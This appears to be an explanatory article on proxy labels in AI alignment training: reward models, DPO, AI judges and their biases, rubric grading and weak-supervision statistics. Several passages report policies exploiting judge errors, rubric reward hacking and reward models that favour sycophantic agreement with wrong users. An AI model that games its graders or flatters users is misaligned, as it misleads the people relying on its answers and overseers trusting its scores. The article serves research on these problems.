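# Proxy labels and weak supervision in AI alignment training, and their statistical pitfalls

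## What proxy labels are and where alignment training uses them

Pretraining trains a language model to predict the next word across a large collection of documents. This objective does not distinguish helpful answers from false or harmful ones. Alignment training is the set of later stages that turn the model into an assistant that behaves as its developers intend. These stages use judgements about whether an answer is acceptable or which of two answers is better. A recorded judgement is a label, and whatever produces it (a person, a written rule, a program, another model) is a labeller.

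The gold label is the judgement that a study treats as correct, usually a careful human's. Careful humans are slow and expensive, so most training relies heavily on proxy labels, which are cheaper substitutes for gold labels. Training on proxy labels known to contain errors is called weak supervision. A common proxy labeller is an AI judge, a language model that receives a prompt with one or two answers and returns a score or a choice.

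### The training pipeline

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes its stages. In the first, instruction tuning, developers train the pretrained model on roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people. Whoever adds an answer to the training set implicitly labels it as good.

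For comparison labels, which come next, the tuned model writes two or more answers to a prompt and a labeller picks the better one. Interfaces often offer a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training usually keeps only which answer was preferred. The label is relative, so both answers may be wrong.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimize, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*:

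$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a labeller picks the first answer depends only on the gap between the scores: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this score as a single number. Its training loss, for a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, is

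$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order is reversed.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model being trained, now called the policy and written π, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is

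$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from a reference model (normally the instruction-tuned model it started as), and a larger β keeps it closer. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that wanders far from familiar answers can collect high scores for bad ones.

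The reinforcement learning stage needs a label for every answer the policy samples. No person has seen those answers, so the reward model supplies all of the labels. Even if careful people made every comparison used to train the reward model, the policy still trains on proxy labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β). Solving that for *r* expresses the score through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the result into Bradley–Terry gives

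$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The DPO loss falls when training raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected answer's. Basic DPO needs no labels on freshly sampled answers, but it inherits any flaws in the comparisons collected beforehand. Lambert notes that most popular DPO datasets now get those comparisons from a strong model rather than from people.

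When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a function that has unit tests, developers can replace the reward model with that program. It gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. These rewards are also labels, and they are proxies whenever a wrong answer can pass the check. A faulty function can pass its unit tests, for example, because they cover only the cases their author thought of.

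Some 2026 training recipes also label every token (word fragment) of an answer. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes an answer, and specialist teacher models give a probability for each token, which training uses as the target. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash technical report was the first to document the modern form of this method. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten teachers.

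The last stage is evaluation, where developers check whether the training worked. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a person or a model must again judge the answers. Early chat benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval already used models like GPT-4 as judges.

### Why gold labels run short

The most obvious reason to use AI labels instead of human ones is price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million comparison pairs. At those rates, human labels would have cost between one and ten million dollars, and AI labels under ten thousand.

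Time matters as well. A typical contract with a data vendor, in Lambert's account, delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early ones while the instructions settle. A small contract of this sort runs to about 500,000 dollars. And the labels go stale. Comparisons seem to help most when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it, so each new version of the model creates fresh demand. (Lambert says that this need is not well documented, though the repeated rounds of collection behind Llama 2 and early versions of Claude fit it.)

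Alignment training still uses human labels. Models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, but people still help judge which of two answers is better. Academic work finds that AI labels perform about as well as human labels for these judgments, while the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. It is not settled which tasks AI labels are good enough for, and companies do not publish the comparison with human labels that would settle it.

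### Describing a labeller's errors

Some judges mark individual answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Such a judge's sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that it marks acceptable, and its specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that it marks unacceptable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes AI judges by these two numbers and estimates them from a calibration set, a small sample with both human and machine labels.

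Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently, the rate at which a labeller accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. A perfect labeller has J = 1. A labeller that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate has J = 0, and its labels carry no information about whether an answer is good.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of acceptable answers and rejects 80% of unacceptable ones, so its J is 0.7. If 600 of a model's 1,000 answers are acceptable, the judge accepts 540 of those and 80 of the 400 unacceptable ones, for a score of 62%, close to the true 60%. If the model improves until 900 answers are acceptable, the judge accepts 810 of those and 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones, for a score of 83% when the true figure is 90%. The measured gain is 21 points, which is 0.7 times the real gain of 30. The raw score overstates weak models and understates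 strong ones, but it can be corrected if the two rates are known.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, can be high even when the labeller is useless. If 95% of a model's answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts every answer is right 95% of the time, even though its J is 0. The judge with J = 0.7 is right only 89.5% of the time on the same answers.

Sensitivity and specificity are averages, so they don't show which answers the judge gets wrong. The 80 bad answers it accepted out of 400 are random errors if nothing about them, beyond being bad, predicts the mistake. The error is systematic if it depends on features such as length, style or which model wrote the answer, as when most of the 80 are long and confident. J is 0.7 in both cases, but the effects on training differ. With enough labels, random errors weaken the signal without favoring any particular kind of answer, while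 systematic errors train the model to treat long, confident answers as good, and more labels of the same kind reinforce this.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". This is a sensible starting assumption. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) list documented biases of AI judges towards longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models like themselves. They warn that mixing a few human labels with many AI labels does not generally remove these biases. But "low-bias" is relative, since Lambert also describes human comparisons that reward flattery and length. He gives no measured error rates for the rule.

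### When the data change

A labeller's error rates measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which people made or checked the labels and the data on which they use them.

The inputs may change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose the judge above rejects 90% of bad short answers but only 60% of bad long ones, and two thirds of the bad answers in the calibration set were short, which gives the specificity of 80%. If the model then starts writing only long answers, specificity drops to 60% and J to 0.5 (with sensitivity unchanged), even though the judge would still grade any given answer the same way.

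The share of each true label may change instead, which is called label shift. The judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while the proportion of its positive labels that are wrong changes. If 600 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the judge accepts 620, and about 13% of those are bad. If only 200 are acceptable, it accepts 340, and 47% of those are bad.

Finally, the relation between the labels and the truth may change, so that the same kind of answer gets a different label although its real quality has not changed. A developer can cause this suddenly by replacing the model used as the judge. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) define a closely related change called supervision drift, in which P(*y*|*x*,*c*) ≠ P(*y*|*x*,*c*′), where *y* is the proxy label, *x* the item's features and *c* and *c*′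 two contexts. They distinguish it from concept drift, in which the true answer itself changes.

Their example comes from biology, where they predicted a proxy for how well a gene-silencing tool had worked. The predictions had a rank correlation with the proxy of 0.44 within one set of cells and about 0.40 when transferred from another cell line, but close to zero when transferred from day 2 to day 7. The relationship between the features and the proxy therefore no longer held by day 7. Nobody observed the tool's true effect, so the experiment can't show whether the relationship between the proxy and the true effect had changed too.

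Alignment training is prone to all of these because the policy changes as it learns. Its answers may get longer, and more of them may be acceptable. If training rewards answers that the judge wrongly accepts, the policy will produce more of them.

### Training a model and measuring one

A proxy label can serve two purposes, and a labeller good enough for one may not be good enough for the other. One purpose is measurement, which usually aims to estimate a single number, such as the share of acceptable answers. Labelling errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that estimate, and a calibration set can reveal the remaining error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that raw judge scores are not unbiased estimates of a model's accuracy, and advises evaluators to report the judge's estimated sensitivity, specificity and J alongside the result.

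When labels are used for training, each one changes the model's parameters, and the model learns whatever features the labels reward. Adjusting a score later does not undo this. But a noisy labeller may still train a decent model if its errors are random and its labels plentiful, even though its raw scores would be a poor measure of the result.

Problems are most likely when the same labeller provides both the training signal and the evaluation. If a judge scores long answers too highly, training on its labels will teach the model to write longer answers, which the judge will then score as an improvement. Agreement between the training signal and the evaluation is not good evidence of improvement in that case, because both contain the same error.

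### Gold labels are often proxies too

All of these error rates assume that the gold label is right, but often it is just the best label available. Human raters disagree, and in some comparisons neither response is clearly better. Lambert reproduces a pair of responses that ChatGPT showed him, which were so similar in content that either choice would have been defensible. He also lists open questions in the field, including whether paid workers follow the instructions or their own values, whether their choices match those of the model's eventual users, and whether disagreement between raters is noise or information.

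If gold labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, a flawless judge will agree with them only 90% of the time and look worse than it is. But if the human raters and the AI judge both overrate confident prose, they will agree on the answers they misjudged, and the judge's measured J will be too high.

Some studies use a model's labels as the standard for comparison. Xia and colleagues test their methods for correcting biased AI labels on sentiment generation, summarization and dialogue, and compare the results with a model trained entirely on "clean" labels. Where human labels were unavailable, they used a model to supply the clean ones. Getting close to that baseline is evidence that the correction can recover one labeller's judgements from another labeller's imperfect approximations of them. How closely the result matches what people would have chosen depends on how well the model that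 supplied the clean labels reflects human judgement, which only human labels can measure.

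## Sources of proxy labels and the errors each makes

### AI judges applying written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. People supplied only about ten written principles and a few examples for the prompts. In the first stage, a model answered requests designed to draw out harmful content, then repeatedly criticized its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The developers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The developers trained the reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

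Written principles replaced human labels that also had a systematic error. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to dodge controversial questions. With written principles, developers could change what they asked for without collecting new labels.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human labels. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Their judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, read a post and two summaries, reasoned about their quality, and then assigned probabilities to the answers "1" and "2". They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The AI labels matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, and with the best prompts on 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, at less than a tenth of the cost. Human evaluators liked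 summaries from the models trained on AI and human labels equally often. In the harmlessness task, they rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, against 76% from the one trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues compare their 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73 to 77% of the same dataset. But they kept only the pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison favours the AI judge.

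Lambert traces the spread of AI judges from preference labels to evaluation and then to rewards for tasks with no checkable answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds the filtering of synthetic training data to these uses. It also describes judges that run code, open files or search the web before deciding. A judge that reads only the transcript of an agent's work may be unable to tell whether the agent really changed a file.

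The same limit applies to ordinary text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three judges could find claims that a source document did not support. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Youden's J rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55. The judges' prices differed more than tenfold, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document.

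### Style, length and position

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured three such biases in five models, using pairs of answers built to be equally good, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the answer with the feature, minus the share on which it picked the other answer. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always picked the answer with the feature.

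| Judge | Style (markdown over plain prose) | Length (longer over shorter) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The style scores could reflect a real gain in readability. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though the sample is small.

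The length test paired an answer with a padded version of itself. Claude's score of −0.12 comes from a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so its preference for short answers is much less certain than Llama's for long ones. When the longer answer was more complete, every judge chose it at least 88% of the time.

In Soumik's test, position bias was at most 0.04 in all five models. It had been a serious problem in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time after two similar answers were swapped, and Claude-v1 only 24%. But Soumik's test used identical answers, which are easy to recognize as a tie, and order still mattered on real pairs. Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, and 33% of the pairs ended up tied.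 With a prompt that asked for more careful reasoning, the figure was 12.5%.

Position bias is the easiest of the three to handle. If developers randomize the order of the answers, it becomes random error, because an answer's position is then unrelated to its content. Markdown and length are part of the answer itself, so shuffling doesn't remove the biases they cause.

### How often judges and people agree

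The usual argument for AI judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

More recent studies often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

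Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, kappa for whether a response broke a given rule was 0.71 between judge and human and 0.76 between two humans. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges reached 0.77 to 0.84 on three scores, each within the range found between pairs of human experts. Judge-human and human-human agreement were both low in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which sorted responses by how far a model revised a claim after a user objected. The judge's kappa was 0.52 and a second human's was 0.54. Merging neighboring categories raised the judge's kappa to 0.67.

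How good a language model looks as a labeller depends on which humans it is compared with. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) relabelled texts from 14 papers and measured agreement with human coders by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also handles larger panels and ordered scales. Language models averaged 0.33 and crowd workers 0.20, so a model can label better than a crowd worker and still agree poorly with careful coders.

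A high average can come mostly from easy items. In Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the two models being compared grew further apart in quality. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a starker case, on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Across all pairs, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores. Among the true matches alone it was 0.23 to 0.41, under prompts that revealed the correct label. The overall figure mostly shows that the judges could tell matches from non-matches. (People gave nearly all of the matches high scores, which left little variation to correlate with, so the low figure is partly a statistical effect.)

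He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, grouped items by how much people agreed about them. In one dataset, six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) described its change. The "human rater" column below compares each person's ratings with the median of the other five.

| Messages | Claude Opus 4.8 with the human median (alpha) | Human rater with the other five (alpha) |
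|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| All six people agreed (34) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Ratings differed by two points or more (180) | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The judge agreed poorly with the human median on contested messages, but so did each person. On messages where people agreed with each other, the judge matched the median less well than individual people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were also below the human figure overall, and none of the three models was consistently better than the older judges from the original studies.

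He and colleagues also explain why model judges sometimes appear to beat people. When people rated how well the messages explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the median of six human raters, while the raters had only 0.69 with each other. But a median is less noisy than a single rating, and a person compared with the median of the other five scored 0.78, slightly above GPT-4. Selecting items on which certain raters disagree can also make a judge look better than people, because it automatically lowers those raters' agreement. On disputed code summaries, a human rater put in the judge's place appeared to lead by about as much as the judge did.

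The figures on close comparisons probably matter more for training than the average does, because reinforcement learning often compares several answers from one policy to the same prompt. These answers tend to be more alike than answers from two different models.

### What debiasing prompts achieve and cost

One response to these biases is to change the judge's instructions. Soumik's strongest method on ordinary chat questions asked the judge for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ran each pair in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. Agreement with people rose from 58% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no detectable gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

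On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the same method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73% to 65%. Ties explain much of the difference. People sometimes chose a tie on the chat questions, so a tie could be correct there, but one answer in each LLMBar pair is always better. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered no judge's accuracy on either dataset, but it reduced style bias only partly, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

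Telling a judge to ignore presentation has a less obvious drawback. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) first gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one decorated with source titles and citation markers. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 86% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. The remaining verdicts were ties or favored the plain answer. The paper then tested increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. Under the strictest instructions, judges never chose a worse answer that carried citations, and they still picked a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time.

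The damage appeared on closer pairs, where both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 cases. Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude picked the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%, and the rest were ties. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5's rate fell by 98 points, to 2%. This prompt practically required a tie whenever both answers were correct, and the researchers treat it as a stress test. The losses under the milder prompt are more worrying because it resembles instructions people use. A tie also gives no chosen and rejected answer to train on, so a training set built with such a prompt loses many of its close comparisons.

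Zhao and colleagues restored most of the judges' lost ability by using two model calls. The first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, its evidence and any gaps, and the second compares the records. With this method, the three judges picked the better answer 97 to 100% of the time. It costs five to six times as much as a single call, or about two cents per comparison with GPT-5.5. The first call already does part of the judging by listing missing evidence, so the result doesn't show how much the second call contributes.

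### Rubrics scored item by item

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria written for a particular prompt, such as "states the maximum safe dose". A judge marks each criterion as met (*g_k* = 1) or not met (*g_k* = 0). Each has a weight *w_k*, negative if it describes something the answer should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

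$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 2, plus −2 for recommending a dangerous drug. A safe answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75, but if the judge wrongly credits the second, the score rises to 1. The sum also loses information, because a safe answer that meets only the first criterion scores 0.58, the same as one that meets only the second and third. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* and instead treat the pattern of marks as evidence about a single underlying quality.

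Longer lists of criteria require more judgements. Training prompts in *Autorubric* (2026) had 7.4 criteria on average. Yazdani and colleagues select the most informative criteria for each prompt. Their model, trained with half as many judgements, scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the errors of five graders on answers to 2,000 medical and science prompts. The gold label was a majority vote of three stronger models, not people. GPT-5 wrongly credited an answer with meeting a rubric criterion in about 4% of all verdicts and wrongly denied credit in about 3%. For GPT-4o-mini on science prompts, the figures were 20% and 4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest grader, wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria and wrongly denied only 1%. All five graders wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly denied it, so rubric scores tend to be too high.

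These errors are systematic. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs. In 36% of cases the grader credited an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% it treated something implied or missing as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mere match of topic. The weaker of two graders made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

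Errors can enter before grading starts, when the rubric is written. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared rubrics written by three models with human-revised versions on 200 training examples. The revised versions were generally stricter. If a rubric is too lenient, even a grader that applies it perfectly would give too much credit.

### Rules, programs and answer checkers

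A hand-written rule takes almost no compute to run, and the effort is in writing and maintaining it. You et al. note that such automatic metrics are efficient and reproducible but work poorly on open-ended answers. A rule's errors are systematic because it treats the same kind of input the same way every time. For example, a rule that counts every answer opening with an apology as a refusal will mislabel every helpful answer that opens with one, and producing more labels will not correct the error.

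Programs that test meaning are more flexible. Kumar and colleagues built one around a small entailment model, which only checks whether one statement follows from another. When given the source document, the program found 93% of the errors in grounded text, compared with 92% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. Its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, on summaries, which paraphrase their source heavily.

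Developers can also split the scoring between a judge and a program. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge copies the predicted value out of the response for some criteria, and a program scores that value. The judge's opinion no longer affects those scores, but the judge can still copy the wrong value.

Answer checkers compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. The reference helps when a question has one right answer. On ten maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with its ordinary prompt. It did so in 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference. But references cause errors when several answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.

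Checkers also reject valid answers that look unfamiliar. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many language communities, individual judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers but 25 to 29% of valid alternatives. Using such a checker as a reward would discourage unusual correct answers. A second checker would catch only some of these mistakes, since the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. The judges' agreement with people also varied by language, from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

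### Agreement among a model's own samples

A model can supply labels without a reference answer or a separate judge. For example, it can answer the same maths problem 15 times, and developers then treat the most common final answer as correct. The drawback is that the model must generate extra answers.

Suppose a model answers a question 15 times independently, and each time it has a 60% chance of being right and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The majority answer is then right 79% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is right 21% of the time. With more samples, these figures approach 100% and 0%. Voting therefore reduces the random variation between attempts but makes a consistent misconception look more certain.

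A judge can also average several of its own judgements, with mixed results. Bai and colleagues sampled five chains of reasoning for each comparison and found that averaging the resulting probabilities gave a small improvement. Lee and colleagues found that a similar method reduced agreement with human labels.

### Reward models and other weaker labellers

A smaller labeling model costs less but is usually less accurate. In Lee and colleagues' tests, labels from the largest version of PaLM 2 matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, compared with 74% for a smaller version and 63% for the smallest. They suspect that greater position bias in the small models explains part of the drop.

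Reward models are often small too, and training queries them constantly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public benchmark. All five had length biases, but in different directions. An older model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

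The models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Another test added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The models then scored the answer that agreed with the user higher in 24 to 63% of cases. Training with such scores would encourage confident, agreeable answers whether or not they were true.

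Fein and colleagues found a subtler bias towards the phrasing of particular language models. They compared the probability of each of 4,800 answers under one language model with its median probability under nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under one model resembles that model's own writing. They then correlated this measure with the reward. Across the ten language models, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some of them. These larger correlations correspond to 4 to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. The test did not control for answer quality, so part of the correlation may come from real differences in quality.

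Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. The researchers found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and subtracted it. Across the five models, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length, among answers to the same prompt, from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the biases about position and doubt. The method failed for agreement with the user because it also removed agreement with users who were right.

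### The sources compared

Most of the errors measured so far are systematic.

| Source | Cost | Typical error | Mostly random or systematic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge with written principles | About 0.1 to 2 cents per comparison | Favors markdown, citations or length; misses what it was not shown | Systematic; position bias becomes random if the order is randomized |
| Rubric scored item by item | Grows with the number of criteria | Credits partial or implied content; lenient criteria | Systematic, towards too much credit |
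| Hand-written rule or program | Almost nothing per label, plus writing it | Fails on wording or cases its author did not expect | Systematic |
| Answer checker | One judge call plus a reference answer | Rejects valid alternatives | Systematic |
| Agreement among own samples | Several extra answers per prompt | Confirms a repeated mistake | Systematic; voting removes much of the random part |
| Reward model or smaller judge | One pass through a small model, plus any training | Lower accuracy; favors confidence, agreement and familiar phrasing | Both, with well-documented systematic errors |

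## Combining several imperfect labellers

Every cheap labeller makes mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to combine the answers of several. Suppose three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), which comes to 89.6%. But if the three always give the same answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the second and third labellers add cost without improving accuracy.

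A plain vote also gives accurate and inaccurate labellers equal weight. To weight them properly, developers need to know how accurate each one is, which normally takes gold labels. Statisticians have found ways to estimate accuracy from the labellers' agreement alone.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating labellers' error rates when the true labels are unknown. Their model gives each labeller its own error rates, which for yes/no labels amount to a sensitivity and a specificity. It assumes that the labellers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. This means that, among items with the same true label, one labeller's error on an item doesn't change the probability that another labeller also got it wrong.

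The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and works out how often each labeller would be wrong if that guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to labellers that appear accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

With three labellers, a simple case needs only a little algebra. Suppose the true label *Y* is +1 or −1 equally often, labeller *i* votes λ_i = +1 or −1, and each labeller is as accurate on positive items as on negative ones. Write *a_i* for its accuracy and *m_i* = 2*a_i* − 1, which here equals Youden's J. The product λ_i*Y* is +1 when the labeller is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is *m_i*. Because *Y*² = 1,

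$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i \lambda_j] = \mathbb{E}[(\lambda_i Y)(\lambda_j Y)] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j Y] = m_i m_j$$

The second equality is where independence comes in. The left-hand side needs no gold labels, because if two labellers agree on a share *g_ij* of the items, it equals 2*g_ij* − 1. Three labellers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the first labeller is

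$$m_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose three labellers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The first and third agree 66% of the time, and the second and third 62%. Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can compute 2*g* − 1 for each pair, where *g* is the pair's agreement rate, and get 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *m*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first labeller's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

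Agreement rates would stay the same if every labeller reversed all its votes, so the method relies on the assumption that the labellers are mostly better than chance. It also needs many items, because even with 1,000 the typical sampling error in an agreement rate is about 1.5 points. If the second and third labellers agreed on 60.5% of items instead of 62%, the first labeller's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to nearly 93%. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses triplets of labellers to speed up weak supervision.

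### From votes to a trained model

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) turned this kind of model into a way of making training sets. Users write labelling functions instead of labelling items by hand. Each function is a small program that votes +1 or −1 on an item or abstains. To find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, for example, one function might check a database of known links and another might look for the word "causes". In the simplest version, each function has a fixed chance of voting and a fixed chance of being right when it votes. The method picks the values that make the observed votes most probable.

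The estimated accuracies then turn the votes on each item into a soft label, the probability that the true label is positive. With balanced classes and independent errors, each positive vote multiplies the odds by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is that labeller's accuracy, and each negative vote divides them by the same amount. If the 90% labeller above votes yes and the other two vote no, the odds are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 0.96, a probability of 49%, whereas a majority vote would record a no. If only the 80% labeller votes no, the odds are 5.25 and the probability is 84%.

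Finally, a model trains on the soft labels. The loss for an item with probability *p* is *p* times the loss for a positive label plus (1 − *p*) times the loss for a negative one. An item at 49% therefore pushes the model towards an uncertain prediction, and an item at 84% pushes it towards a positive one.

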